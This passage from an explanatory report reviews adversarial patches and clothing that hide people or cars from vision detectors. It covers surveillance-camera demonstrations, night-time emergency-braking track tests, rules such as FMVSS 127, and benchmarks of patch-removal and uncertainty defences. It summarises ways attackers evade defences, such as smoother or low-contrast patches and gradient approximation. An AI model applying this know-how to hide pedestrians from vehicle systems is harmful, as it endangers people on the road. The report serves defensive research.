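In other respects, a pedestrian should be harder to hide than a sign, because clothing folds and its wearer turns, while a sign is flat and rigid and faces the traffic. Some emergency braking systems also don't depend on a camera alone. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* reports that eight small SUVs tested earlier in full darkness included systems with one camera, two cameras, a camera and radar, and only radar. Printed colours would not affect a radar-only system.

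The results for signs therefore don't show whether adversarial clothing would hide people from production cars. No one appears to have published a test of whether a production car brakes for a person or dummy wearing it. Such a test would not be hard to set up, because test tracks already have moving dummies in ordinary clothes. A tester could dress one in a printed adversarial pattern and compare the result with the same garment in random colours. The comparison matters because production cars often hit dummies in plain clothes too, as the tests below show.

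### Patterns in front of surveillance cameras

The public demonstrations of 2026 targeted surveillance cameras. In August, the security specialist Bill Swearingen presented his noRecognition project at Def Con, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. He and Donut Media, which makes videos about cars, covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in one of his patterns and drove it past a licence-plate camera made by Flock Safety. According to TechSpot, Swearingen said afterwards that they had proved the pattern effective.

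The longer account in September was less favourable. According to Carscoops (2026), the camera classified the bare Yaris as a vehicle with more than 90% confidence, and Swearingen says it saves a picture only above 75%. The camera still detected the car with its bodywork covered, and at some moments the pattern seemed to make no difference. It failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows, which made the car unfit to drive.

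Covering the windows also added more of the pattern while hiding the glass, one of the features that make a car recognizable. Without a test of a plain or random wrap over the same windows, nobody can tell which change defeated the camera.

Swearingen searched for patterns with a program that alters a pattern whenever a detector still recognises the object under it. By August he had run about 31 million digital tests and beaten all 11 open-source models he tried. But he told Fast Company Middle East (*AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?*, 2026) that he was still looking for one pattern that works across many models. That is the harder problem for anyone who doesn't know which model a camera uses. In June, testing printed fabric against physical cameras was still a goal of the project, according to Startland News' *No Recognition* (2026). He keeps his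 strongest patterns private so that camera makers can't train against them, which also prevents outsiders from testing them.

Clothing already on sale has done better in at least one informal trial. For Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review*, a reviewer walked past a consumer security camera that sends an alert when it detects a person. It sent one when the reviewer wore reflective glasses, but not when the reviewer wore any of the printed products from two small brands. The trial involved only one person and one inexpensive camera. The security writer Bruce Schneier worries that such clothing is mostly "security theater" and argues in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that nobody has reason to trust it without serious testing.

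Even if a garment had been well tested against security cameras, the results would tell road users little about how a vehicle would respond to them. When a security camera misses someone, it fails to send an alert, which is what the wearer wanted. The camera is also fixed, has no radar and doesn't have to decide within a second or two whether to stop.

### Reflective clothing and emergency brakes

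The best evidence on production emergency brakes comes from tests without an attacker. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the full results of the night tests in which the Honda and Mazda did not slow for reflective strips. The Honda, Mazda and Subaru were all 2023 models. The dummy wore black clothes, white clothes, a reflective jacket over black trousers, or black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. The crosswalk was either unlit or lit at 10 lux or at the 20 lux that US authorities recommend.

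The table shows what percentage of its speed each car had lost on average with its low beams on. A figure of 100% means that the car stopped in time.

| Car | Crosswalk lighting | Black | White | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 38% | 53% | 0% |
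| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 33% | 58% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |
| Subaru Forester | None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Subaru Forester | 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| Subaru Forester | 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The Honda did as badly with the jacket as with the strips. But the Mazda slowed more for the jacket than for black clothes when the crosswalk was dark or dimly lit, and less when it was fully lit. The effect of reflective clothing therefore depends on where the reflective material is, how much light there is and which car is approaching.

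Some of the differences may be noise. The Subaru made 53 runs under 13 conditions, or about four per condition, and the other two cars probably made a similar number. With so few runs, a single run can shift an average a lot, which may be why the Honda seemed to do better for white clothes in 10 lux than in 20. The zeros are more convincing because they repeat across all three light levels.

Partial braking still helps because the energy of an impact grows with the square of the speed. A car that has lost 39% of its speed hits with 0.61² = 37% of the energy. But the Honda hit the dummy in 84% of its runs and the Mazda in 88%. These totals cover all the outfits, so they don't show how much more often either car hit a dummy in reflective clothes.

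With black clothes on the unlit road, high beams made the Honda slow by 40% instead of not at all, and the Mazda by 68% instead of 30%. IIHS did not try high beams with the other outfits, so it is unknown whether stronger light would have made the strips easier or harder to recognise as part of a person.

Accident records, like the track tests, show that darkness is the main weakness. IIHS found earlier that pedestrian emergency braking reduces the rate of pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but makes almost no difference on dark roads. About 77% of US pedestrian deaths in 2023 happened at night.

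### Improvement since 2019

Later car models do better at night. AAA, the US motoring club, repeated a 2019 test with newer versions of the same four cars for *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025). Each car drove at 40 km/h, on low beams and without street lights, towards an adult dummy crossing at walking pace. The driver released the accelerator within half a second of a warning but never braked. AAA then dressed the dummy in a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective material, meeting the standard commonly used for US road workers' clothing, and also tested both outfits in daylight.

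The table gives the number of runs in which each car avoided the dummy. The 2019 column is for older versions of the cars.

| Car | Night, 2019 | Night, ordinary clothes | Night, high-visibility | Day, ordinary clothes | Day, high-visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord (2024) | 0 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Toyota Camry (2025) | 0 of 4 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
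| Chevrolet Malibu (2025) | 0 of 4 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 (2025) | 0 of 4 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| All four | 0 of 16 | 12 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Night avoidance rose from 0% to 60% in six years. Overall, high-visibility clothing made almost no difference at night, with 13 successes compared with 12. The Accord was an exception. In all five of its night runs with the clothing, it gave no warning, did not brake and hit the dummy at full speed.

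The Accord's result alone could be due to chance. The car responded in three of five runs with ordinary clothes and in none with reflective ones, and a gap at least that large would occur about 17% of the time if the clothes made no difference. But the CR-V, another Honda, never slowed for a reflective jacket or strips in the IIHS tests, which makes a real weakness much more likely. The Accord also stopped for the fluorescent outfit in every daytime run, so the problem is probably how the reflective material looks under headlights, not the colour of the clothes.

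The Malibu's apparent improvement, from one success to three, is weaker evidence because a gap at least that large would occur by chance about half the time.

### Detected but not avoided

On a test track, a car can detect a dummy and still hit it. In all five daytime runs with ordinary clothes, the Tesla warned the driver when it was more than 23 metres from the dummy, so it had detected something to avoid. Yet it never applied its emergency brake. It slowed only through regenerative braking, which starts when the driver lifts off the accelerator. AAA writes in its discussion that this was enough to avoid an impact, but its run-by-run results include two impacts at about 26 km/h. With the high-visibility clothing, the warnings came slightly later on average, but the car applied its emergency brake every time.

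What a hiding attack would have to do also depends on when the car brakes. In the night runs with ordinary clothes, the Camry began to brake about 13 metres from the dummy on average and the Tesla about 3 metres. The A4 patch in the drive-up test hid its wearer only within about 4 metres. A pattern with that range would take effect too late against a car that brakes as early as the Camry, but it might matter against one that brakes as late as the Tesla, if the car lost track of a pedestrian it had already warned about. Nobody has tested either car with such a pattern.

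AAA and IIHS recorded the cars' behaviour from outside, so their tests can't show which stage of the system failed. Investigators could identify the stage in the Tempe crash only because they had the Uber car's own data, which showed that the software kept relabelling the woman and discarding her tracking history. A carmaker needs to know which stage failed, because a better detector would not have fixed that fault.

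The track results fit three explanations, each placing the failure at a different stage, and the stage matters for judging attacks as well. If reflective strips make the detector detect a person as several fragments, as Kidd and Spivey suggest, they work like a patch that splits a person's box into pieces, and an attacker might learn from them which features the detector depends on. If the camera image is overexposed, or if a later stage discards the reflections as roadside equipment, a pattern designed to exploit the detector would benefit little from the weakness.

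### What the law requires

In April 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, which requires automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks. The system must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness and brake for them at up to 45 mph. In the track tests, the car must avoid touching the dummy. As issued, the rule gave most manufacturers until September 2029 to comply.

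AAA's test differs from the official ones, but three of its four cars hit the dummy at least once at night, which suggests that some manufacturers still had a lot to do in 2025. The official dummy wears a black shirt and blue trousers, so a car could pass and still fail to brake for a road worker in reflective clothing. The rule contains no test with an adversarial pattern. AAA has asked regulators to add high-visibility clothing to their tests, which would also make it harder for a manufacturer to pass by tuning its software to one outfit.

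Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate degree. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make a model err. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

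Article 15 does not become binding on a car's emergency brake on either date. The Act leaves motor vehicles under their own approval laws and instructs the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules for AI safety components in vehicles. Article 15 prescribes no test, speed or pass mark, so its effect on cars will depend on those vehicle rules.

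## Comparative tests of input sanitisation

Input sanitisation is meant to remove an adversarial pattern from an image before the image reaches the detector, so engineers don't have to retrain the detector. Every method has to find the suspicious region and then replace it. A mistake in either step can also hide a person from the detector.

### Measuring texture

Many adversarial patches contain more abrupt changes in brightness than ordinary clothes or walls. Local gradients smoothing (LGS), from 2019, measures these changes between neighbouring pixels and weakens them in regions where they are unusually strong. Those regions stay in the picture but with less contrast.

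Jedi, from 2023, looks for high entropy, which means that the pixel values are hard to predict. In its simplest form, the entropy of a small window is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of pixels with brightness i. A window of 64 identical pixels has an entropy of 0 bits, one that is half black and half white has 1 bit, and one with 64 different values has 6 bits. Jedi marks the high-entropy windows, reconstructs the likely shape of the patch from them and fills it in by extending the surrounding picture inwards.

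Neither Jedi nor LGS can distinguish an adversarial pattern from one that is merely visually busy. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2024) point out in *I Don’t Know You, But I Can Catch You* that Jedi tends to fail with smooth patches and complex backgrounds, and that attackers had already bypassed LGS by 2020. An attacker can make a patch smoother by giving more weight to the total-variation penalty.

### Learning to find patches

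Other methods train a network to recognise patches. *Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021) describes SAC, in which a network estimates the probability that each pixel belongs to a patch and keeps the pixels above 0.5. Because the network may miss part of the patch, a second step completes the shape. If the patch is a square with sides of s pixels, SAC blacks out every s × s square that differs from the network's result in at most γ × s² pixels, where γ is a chosen tolerance. If the network has mislabelled no more pixels than that, the true patch is one of those squares and is completely covered. With s = 100 and γ = 0.2, the limit is 2,000 pixels. An attacker can try to make the network exceed this limit, in which case the guarantee no longer holds.

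NAPGuard, from 2024, is a detector trained to draw boxes around patches, including natural-looking ones, so that software can mask them out.

PAD needs no example patches. Jing, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PAD*, start from the observation that a patch has little to do with its surroundings. PAD compares each window of the picture with its neighbours using mutual information,

I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A|B),

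which measures how much knowing region B reduces the uncertainty about region A. A low value suggests a patch. PAD also compresses the picture again at several quality levels, because a patch from another image file may change by a different amount from the rest of the picture. It combines both clues into a map of suspicious areas. A general-purpose network, the Segment Anything Model (SAM), then outlines the objects and surfaces in the picture. If the suspicious areas cover a large enough share of an outlined region, PAD paints the entire region black.

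### Comparing a picture with what a model expects

Generative models can find patches because they learn what normal pictures look like. DIFFender uses a diffusion model to locate regions that don't fit and repaint them.

Lin and colleagues' NutNet uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. NutNet splits each picture into blocks, rebuilds them and masks any block whose rebuilt version differs too much from the original. An autoencoder that could rebuild anything would never flag a patch, so Lin and colleagues trained theirs only on clean pictures and deliberately limited its ability to rebuild anything else. The network has about 5,000 parameters, compared with about a million for SAC's.

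*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that replacing the patch with something simple, such as black, usually works well. But a black square still covers part of the body, as the random-noise patch did in the 2019 tests, so the detector may miss some people even after the adversarial pattern is completely removed.

### One benchmark for eleven defences

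Developers had tested their defences on different attacks and images, which made the results hard to compare. In August 2025, Zheng and colleagues published a benchmark of 11 defences. They used 13 attacks and 11 detectors to make 94 types of patches, then pasted them onto people in the INRIA and COCO datasets to produce 94,000 images.

The table shows the results of nine of the defences against hiding attacks. It omits the other two because they are certified defences that need stricter assumptions. Ad-YOLO trains a detector to recognise "patch" as an extra class, and Zmask looks for unusually strong activity inside the network. The worst result is the lowest AP across all combinations of attack and detector.

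| Defence | Mean AP for people | Worst AP | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.74 | – | – |
| NutNet | 76.53 | 55.79 | 0.07 s |
| PAD | 76.12 | 40.99 | about 30 s |
| NAPGuard | 75.94 | 46.93 | 0.46 s |
| LGS | 71.58 | 29.55 | 0.83 s |
| Ad-YOLO | 63.12 | 26.59 | 0.06 s |
| SAC | 60.88 | 20.62 | 0.04 s |
| Jedi | 58.85 | 18.96 | 3.4 s |
| Zmask | 56.71 | 6.43 | 0.42 s |
| DIFFender | 56.23 | 11.98 | 12.2 s |

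The top three have almost the same mean, but they differ in their worst results and in speed. A car at 50 km/h travels about 1 metre in the time NutNet takes to process one picture, 6 metres in the time NAPGuard takes, and more than 400 metres in the time PAD takes. Faster computers would shorten these distances, but PAD would need to run hundreds of times faster to be useful in a moving car.

Sanitising the input can also lower a detector's AP. On YOLOv7, which withstood the attacks best, AP was 65.14 without a defence, 63.66 with NutNet and 56.53 with DIFFender.

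The pictures in the benchmark measured only 416 × 416 pixels. Cao and colleagues, who ran the drive-up test with a sheet of paper, also tested PAD and NAPGuard on high-resolution road scenes. On KITTI, a collection of driving scenes, PAD increased the share of pictures with at least one hidden person from 38.37% to 50.68%. It also raised the share on one of the three other driving collections and lowered it slightly on the other two. PAD often missed the small patches and sometimes painted over buildings behind the pedestrians instead.

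NAPGuard's AP for detecting the patches fell from 99.46 on INRIA to between 42.92 and 58.15 on the driving datasets. Cao and colleagues say NAPGuard and PAD both did worse on the driving datasets because they were trained on INRIA. PAD involves no training, so this can't explain its results, though its developers may have chosen settings that suit images like INRIA's.

### Finding the patch and recovering the person

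The benchmark shows that how accurately a defence locates patches is a poor guide to how well it protects people, though some developers judge defences this way. NAPGuard located patches best, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, which was only average at locating them.

Zheng and colleagues measured masking accuracy as the IoU between the mask and the patch. Against the 2019 patch, SAC and NutNet had nearly the same IoU (20.9% and 20.8%), but AP for people was 52.37 with SAC and 72.32 with NutNet.

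Very different masks can have the same IoU. Suppose a patch covers 2,500 pixels. A mask of 500 pixels inside it scores 500/2,500 = 20% and leaves most of the pattern in place. A mask of 12,500 pixels that contains the whole patch also scores 2,500/12,500 = 20%, but it removes the whole pattern. The detector may then find the person again if the extra 10,000 pixels are pavement, but it may not if they include her head and legs.

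Defences located large patches more accurately than small ones but protected people less well against them. One likely reason is that masking a large patch covers more of the body.

### Patches that look natural

Most defences did little against natural-looking patches. The table compares AP for people under the 2019 patch, the animal-like patches from 2021 and the patches from *Diffusion to Confusion*.

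| Defence | 2019 patch | Natural patch, 2021 | Diffusion patch, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.89 | 73.48 | 71.23 |
| SAC | 52.37 | 73.47 | 71.42 |
| Ad-YOLO | 57.34 | 75.48 | 72.16 |
| DIFFender | 51.59 | 67.51 | 72.08 |
| NAPGuard | 74.36 | 81.26 | 74.01 |
| PAD | 68.36 | 83.15 | 84.59 |
| NutNet | 72.32 | 80.50 | 81.32 |

The small gains against natural patches look worse than they are, because these patches are weak attacks and leave less to recover. With PAD or NutNet, the detector still did better against the natural patches than against the 2019 patch. However, image generators may produce natural patches that are also strong, which defences trained on garish patterns could miss.

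Zheng and colleagues found that garish patches resembled one another statistically, while natural patches were less similar to them. A defence trained on garish patches therefore has little basis for recognising a natural one. Researchers had assumed that natural patches evade defences because they contain less fine detail, but when Zheng and colleagues measured the detail, they found little difference between the two kinds.

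Retraining on the benchmark's more varied patches supports this explanation. It raised NAPGuard's result against the diffusion patch from 71.37 to 85.71. It also helped against patches that were not in the training set, but by uneven amounts. Against the patch from *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, SAC's result rose from 4.17 to 71.29, while Ad-YOLO's rose only from 18.29 to 22.36. A more varied training set helps, but how much it helps against a new type of patch is hard to predict.

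### Attackers who know the defence

In the main benchmark, the attacker knew the detector but designed the patch without regard to the defence. An adaptive attacker designs the patch against both, and such attacks have defeated many published defences.

Let g(x) be the cleaned version of picture x and s the detector's score. The attacker wants the gradient of s(g(x)), but g often uses a threshold to decide which pixels to mask. A tiny change to the adversarial pattern doesn't change the mask, so the gradient doesn't show how to avoid masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed that this may stop the standard attack without making the model more robust. The attacker can run the cleaning normally, then calculate the gradient as though the cleaning had left the picture unchanged. If the defence is random, she can average the gradient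 over many runs.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences for image classifiers accepted at a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on making gradients hard for attackers to use, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. Two years later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke another 13 defences, even though the developers had generally tried to test them against adaptive attacks.

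Liu and colleagues had reported that SAC withstood strong adaptive attacks, but in the 2025 benchmark Zheng and colleagues bypassed it easily. They also beat LGS by making patches smoother. PAD held up best, and DIFFender held up better than NutNet.

PAD's result is only weak evidence that it would withstand a more determined attacker. Zheng and colleagues suggest that PAD is hard to attack because SAM is so complex, and DIFFender because its diffusion model is random. Both properties make an attack hard to compute, but the 2018 work showed that better attacks can overcome such obstacles. The explanation for Jedi's relative resistance is more convincing. An attacker can evade Jedi by lowering the patch's entropy, but that also makes the patch a weaker attack.

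Even this doesn't seem to hold for patterns that cover whole garments. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, designed new attacks against several defended versions of Faster R-CNN. The table shows AP for people, which was 96.21 without any attack or defence.

| Defence | 2019 patch | T-shirt patch | Repeating texture | Camouflage clothing |
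|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.99 | 8.93 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| LGS | 24.76 | 3.51 | 3.91 | 4.25 |
| NAPGuard | 47.00 | 10.86 | 2.17 | 0.43 |
| SAC | 57.72 | 35.53 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Jedi | 64.40 | 27.36 | 2.30 | 0.70 |
| ASD | 58.78 | 60.16 | 15.86 | 4.71 |

Several defences helped against patches, but none worked against clothing. LGS made the detector more vulnerable to both patches. The tests were digital and assumed an attacker who knows everything, so they show the worst case. Zhang and colleagues did not test PAD, NutNet or DIFFender.

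ASD, Zhang and colleagues' own method, separates a picture into coarse and fine detail and blurs any region where the detail at some scale is too strong. Against a 2019-style patch made without regard to ASD, AP was 83.75. AP fell to 58.78 when an attacker who knew ASD's threshold restricted the patch to a narrow range of greys, which kept its contrast too low to trigger the blurring. Zhang and colleagues therefore combine ASD with adversarial training, which makes the detector more resistant to faint patterns.

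The choice of detector can matter more than the cleaning. Without any defence, RF-DETR, a newer detector, had an AP of 72.74 against the 2019 type of patch, higher than Faster R-CNN achieved with any of the cleaning methods. With ASD, RF-DETR reached 89.24.

Defences are also unpredictable against real clothing that wasn't designed to evade them, so testing on a single garment can mislead. Zhang and colleagues tested them on two garments made to fool an undefended Faster R-CNN, using 192 video frames of people wearing each. LGS raised AP from 5.94 to 98.83 for the camouflage clothing, but only from 0.23 to 0.44 for the repeating texture. SAC raised AP to 60.80 for the texture but made no difference for the camouflage. Only Jedi did well on both, with 80.36 for the texture and 92.85 for the camouflage.

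*AntiStyler* (2026) masks pixels whose style looks random, needs no training and handles 10 to 12 frames per second. It raised AP under attack by 8 to 15 points. If it depends on a visible property of current patches, attackers may be able to design patterns without that property, as they did against LGS.

### Raising an alarm instead

A system can also leave the pattern in place and only report an attack. *Fight Fire with Fire* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses the weak detections that a patch usually leaves behind. Near any box that scores below the detector's threshold but above 0.05, the defence inserts a small test image, such as a zebra, and runs the detector again. The test image is designed to be fragile, so if the detector misses it, an adversarial patch is probably nearby.

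The software can vary the animal and its position at random, so an attacker has to find one pattern that works with every combination. In tests on 688 pictures, adaptive attacks could not completely bypass the defence. But an attacker can average over random choices here too, and partial success may be enough. The check takes about 0.1 seconds per picture.

### When cleaning removes the person

Zheng and colleagues also printed 30 types of patches and took 540 frames of them at different distances, angles and light levels. Defences that had done well on stored pictures generally did well on these photographs too. PAD was the exception, doing worse than several methods it had beaten on stored pictures. It removed patches, but it often misidentified the people as patches and painted over them too.

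PAD's design suggests a reason for this. A patch pasted into a stored image often has a different compression history from its surroundings. A printed patch is photographed together with the person holding it, so that clue probably disappears. PAD then depends more on whether a region seems unrelated to its surroundings, and a person in front of a plain wall may also seem unrelated to theirs. Because PAD blacks out whole regions outlined by SAM, a suspicious area on someone's jacket can lead it to black out the jacket, or the whole person if SAM outlines them as one region.

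The harm from removing too much of an image depends on the type of attack. In an appearing attack, it often does little damage. When the aim is to keep people visible, removing too much can hide a person, which is what the attacker wanted. This can also happen to people in images that nobody has attacked.

Suppose a share r of pedestrians wear an adversarial pattern. Cleaning makes a share b of them detectable again but hides a share f of everyone else. It reduces the number of missed people only if

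r × b > (1 − r) × f.

If one pedestrian in 100,000 wears such a pattern and cleaning rescues half of them, cleaning prevents more misses than it causes only if it makes the detector miss fewer than about one in 200,000 ordinary pedestrians. Lin and colleagues report that NutNet lowers accuracy on clean pictures by only 0.4%, which is a good result by research standards. But the INRIA test set has just 288 pictures, far too few to measure such a rare error. Even with no errors, a tester would need about 600,000 pedestrians to be 95% confident that the rate was that low.

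Running the detector on both the original and the cleaned picture, and accepting a person found in either, would avoid much of this risk, because a person found in the original normally stays detected even if the cleaning blurs her. ASD does this, combining detections from the original picture with those from three cleaned versions. In one test on Faster R-CNN, this increased the processing time per picture from 22.5 to 56.8 milliseconds. Combining detections also keeps any false ones from the original picture and may add new ones from the cleaned versions, so the car could brake needlessly more often.

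## Uncertainty-aware estimation and attacks on it

Uncertainty-aware estimation is an alternative to cleaning the image. The system reports how uncertain its estimate is and uses both the estimate and the uncertainty to decide how to act. A car, for example, could slow down when it can't confirm that the road ahead is empty. This helps against a hiding attack only if the uncertainty is high during the attack, and an attacker may be able to keep it low.

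### Two reasons to be unsure

*Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data. A pedestrian 80 metres away in fog may cover so few pixels that a post would look the same, and more training would not help. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. A detector trained without pictures of reflective strips may misjudge someone wearing them, and adding such pictures could fix that. Adversarial patterns mostly exploit gaps in what the model has learned, because the picture still clearly shows a person.

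One way to measure epistemic uncertainty is to train several networks from different random starting weights and see whether they agree. Suppose five networks in such an ensemble each estimate a probability of 0.5 that a person is present. They agree that the picture is ambiguous. If they instead give 0.95, 0.90, 0.50, 0.10 and 0.05, the average p is still 0.5, but the networks disagree. The total uncertainty splits into two parts:

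p(1 − p) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the estimate of network i. The first part is aleatoric and the second epistemic. The total is 0.25 in both cases, but the epistemic part is 0 when the networks agree and 0.145 when they don't.

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights θ instead of fixed values. Its prediction for a picture x, after training on data D, is an average over that distribution:

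p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ.

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large network, so engineers approximate it with a sample of networks, such as an ensemble. Monte Carlo dropout takes less computation to train than an ensemble because it uses a single network and switches off a random selection of its units on each run. Running the same picture many times gives a spread of answers, but the repeated runs may take too long for a moving car.

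An evidential network needs only one run. It outputs an amount of evidence for a person, e₁, and an amount against, e₀. The estimated probability is (e₁ + 1)/(e₁ + e₀ + 2) and the uncertainty is 2/(e₁ + e₀ + 2). With no evidence, the probability is 0.5 and the uncertainty is 1. With 99 units on each side, the probability is still 0.5 but the uncertainty is only 0.01. But the network learns how much evidence to output from its training data, so it may output a lot for a picture unlike any in that data.

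### What conformal prediction guarantees

Unlike these methods, conformal prediction offers a guarantee about its uncertainty estimates, and it works with any model. Suppose a tester runs a detector on 999 pedestrians who were not in its training data, sorts the confidence scores, and sets the threshold at the tenth-lowest, say 0.07. If the next pedestrian comes from the same source as the others, that pedestrian's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. The chance that it falls below the threshold is therefore 10 in 1,000, or 1%.

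In general, the method outputs a set of possible labels, and the guarantee is

probability that the set contains the true label ≥ 1 − α,

where α is the error rate the user chooses. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025), in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, point out that the guarantee doesn't depend on the model's accuracy. A poor detector simply needs a lower threshold, which lets in more false detections. The guarantee is also only an average. A detector that misses 1% of pedestrians overall could miss none by day and 5% at night, if a fifth of them are out at night.

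The ranking argument assumes exchangeability, which means that the new case could equally well have been any of the calibration cases. An attacker breaks this assumption by choosing a pattern for its low score. If her pattern pushes every wearer's score below 0.07, the detector misses all of them while still finding 99% of everyone else. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski found that perturbations too faint to notice can drastically reduce how often the prediction set contains the true label.

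Even without an attacker, achieving a low error rate can require many surplus boxes. In *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025) set the threshold of DETR, a transformer-based detector, so that it would output too few boxes in at most 2% of COCO pictures. It then produced an average of 26 boxes per picture, compared with about seven labelled objects. The guarantee covers the number of boxes and not their positions, so a surplus box on a tree could make up for a missing one on a pedestrian. Andéol and colleagues also discarded every box with a confidence below 0.001 beforehand. An attack that pushed a person's box below that level would remove it regardless of the calibrated threshold.

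### When a small probability is enough to brake

Suppose hitting a person is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop. If p is the probability that someone is in the way, driving on has an expected harm equal to 1,000p needless stops, and braking has an expected harm of 1 − p. Braking does less expected harm when p is above 1/1,001, or about 0.001.

Suppose an attack lowers the estimated probability to 0.0005. The expected loss then appears to be 0.5 for driving on and about 1 for braking, so the car drives on. If the system also calculates an upper bound of 0.05 for the probability and acts on that bound, the expected loss from driving on could be as high as 50, so the car brakes.

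Acting on the upper bound leads to many needless stops. In 10,000 situations with the same estimate and the same bound but no attacker, someone would be in the way in five, if the estimates are right. Braking every time would prevent five collisions but cause 9,995 needless stops. That is 1,999 needless stops per collision prevented, about twice as many as the assumed costs justify.

Whether braking is worthwhile depends on how likely the real probability is to be as high as the bound. If there is a 1% chance that the real probability is 0.05 and a 99% chance that it is 0.0005, the average is 0.000995, almost exactly the break-even point. Deliberate attacks are probably much rarer than one situation in 100, so the bound is useful only if it rises when something is wrong and stays low on ordinary empty roads.

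The car could slow instead of stopping. If slowing does a twentieth as much harm as stopping and still leaves time to avoid the person, it is worthwhile when the probability that someone is there exceeds 0.00005. The attacked estimate of 0.0005 would then justify slowing, without any upper bound. But even mild false reactions add up, and abrupt ones are dangerous. *ObjectTransforms for Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction in Vision-Based Perception for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) counts phantom braking as a safety problem alongside missed pedestrians. Its method changes the colours of individual objects and uses the variation in the detector's outputs to filter out false detections.

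### Flagging false objects and patches

Researchers have had some success using uncertainty against appearing attacks. For *APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019), 20 volunteers took 1,011 photographs of 60 printed patches in public places. Each patch was meant to make a detector report something that wasn't there, such as an apple or a person. Patches made for Faster R-CNN caused that detector to report the intended object in 50% of digital tests but only 17% of photographs.

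Braunegg and colleagues then applied dropout near the output of another Faster R-CNN model and measured how much its labels varied between runs. Patches had caused 273 of the model's 4,428 detections on the test photographs, and the variation in labels was effective at separating these from the rest. Many patches had triggered detections of an object other than the intended one, which suggests that the model's classifications were unstable. A patch that triggered detection of its intended object with high confidence might be harder to catch.

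The method examines only the boxes that the detector outputs, so it doesn't address attacks that produce no false detection, as Braunegg and colleagues acknowledge. The right response to an uncertain box also depends on the attack. Discarding it protects against a false object, but if a hiding patch has left a weak, uncertain box around a real person, discarding that box hides the person.

Another option is to look for the patch itself. *Detection of Uncertainty in Exceedance of Threshold (DUET)* (Chua, Yu and colleagues, 2023) trains a partly Bayesian network to estimate the probability that each pixel belongs to a patch. DUET runs the network several times with different weights and treats a pixel as clean only if the upper end of its estimated probability range is below the threshold, the same cautious rule as braking on an upper bound. The raw ranges were too narrow, so the team widened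 them using a separate set of pictures.

The table compares an ordinary network with three versions of DUET. The first two columns of results give the average IoU for the patch and the background, where 1 is perfect. The last column gives the share of an unattacked picture that each network wrongly flagged.

| Bayesian part of the network | Attack used in training | New type of patch | Clean picture flagged |
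|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.868 | 0.519 | 14.6% |
| Whole encoder | 0.922 | 0.654 | 8.3% |
| First three encoder blocks | 0.935 | 0.906 | 1.0% |
| Decoder | 0.870 | 0.869 | 0.0% |

DUET did much better than the ordinary network on a type of patch it had not seen, and flagged less of the clean pictures. But the ordinary network lacked both Bayesian layers and the cautious rule, so the comparison can't show which of the two helped. Chua and colleagues also chose the best versions after seeing these results, and another version, with every layer Bayesian, failed to train properly. The pictures were of flowers, road signs and food, so the test doesn't show whether a detector would find a person again after software removed the flagged pixels.

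### Uncertainty where there is no box

Confidence scores and error margins are attached to predicted boxes, so they don't help once a box has disappeared. Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk (2025), in *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space*, argue that ordinary detectors give no usable probability that an area without boxes is empty. These detectors are trained to treat everything outside the labelled boxes as background. A planner checking whether its path is clear therefore has to treat missing detections as evidence of an empty road.

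Their alternative is a network that estimates a density of objects, λ, at every point in the picture. Adding up the density over a region A gives the expected number of object centres there, and the probability that the region contains none is

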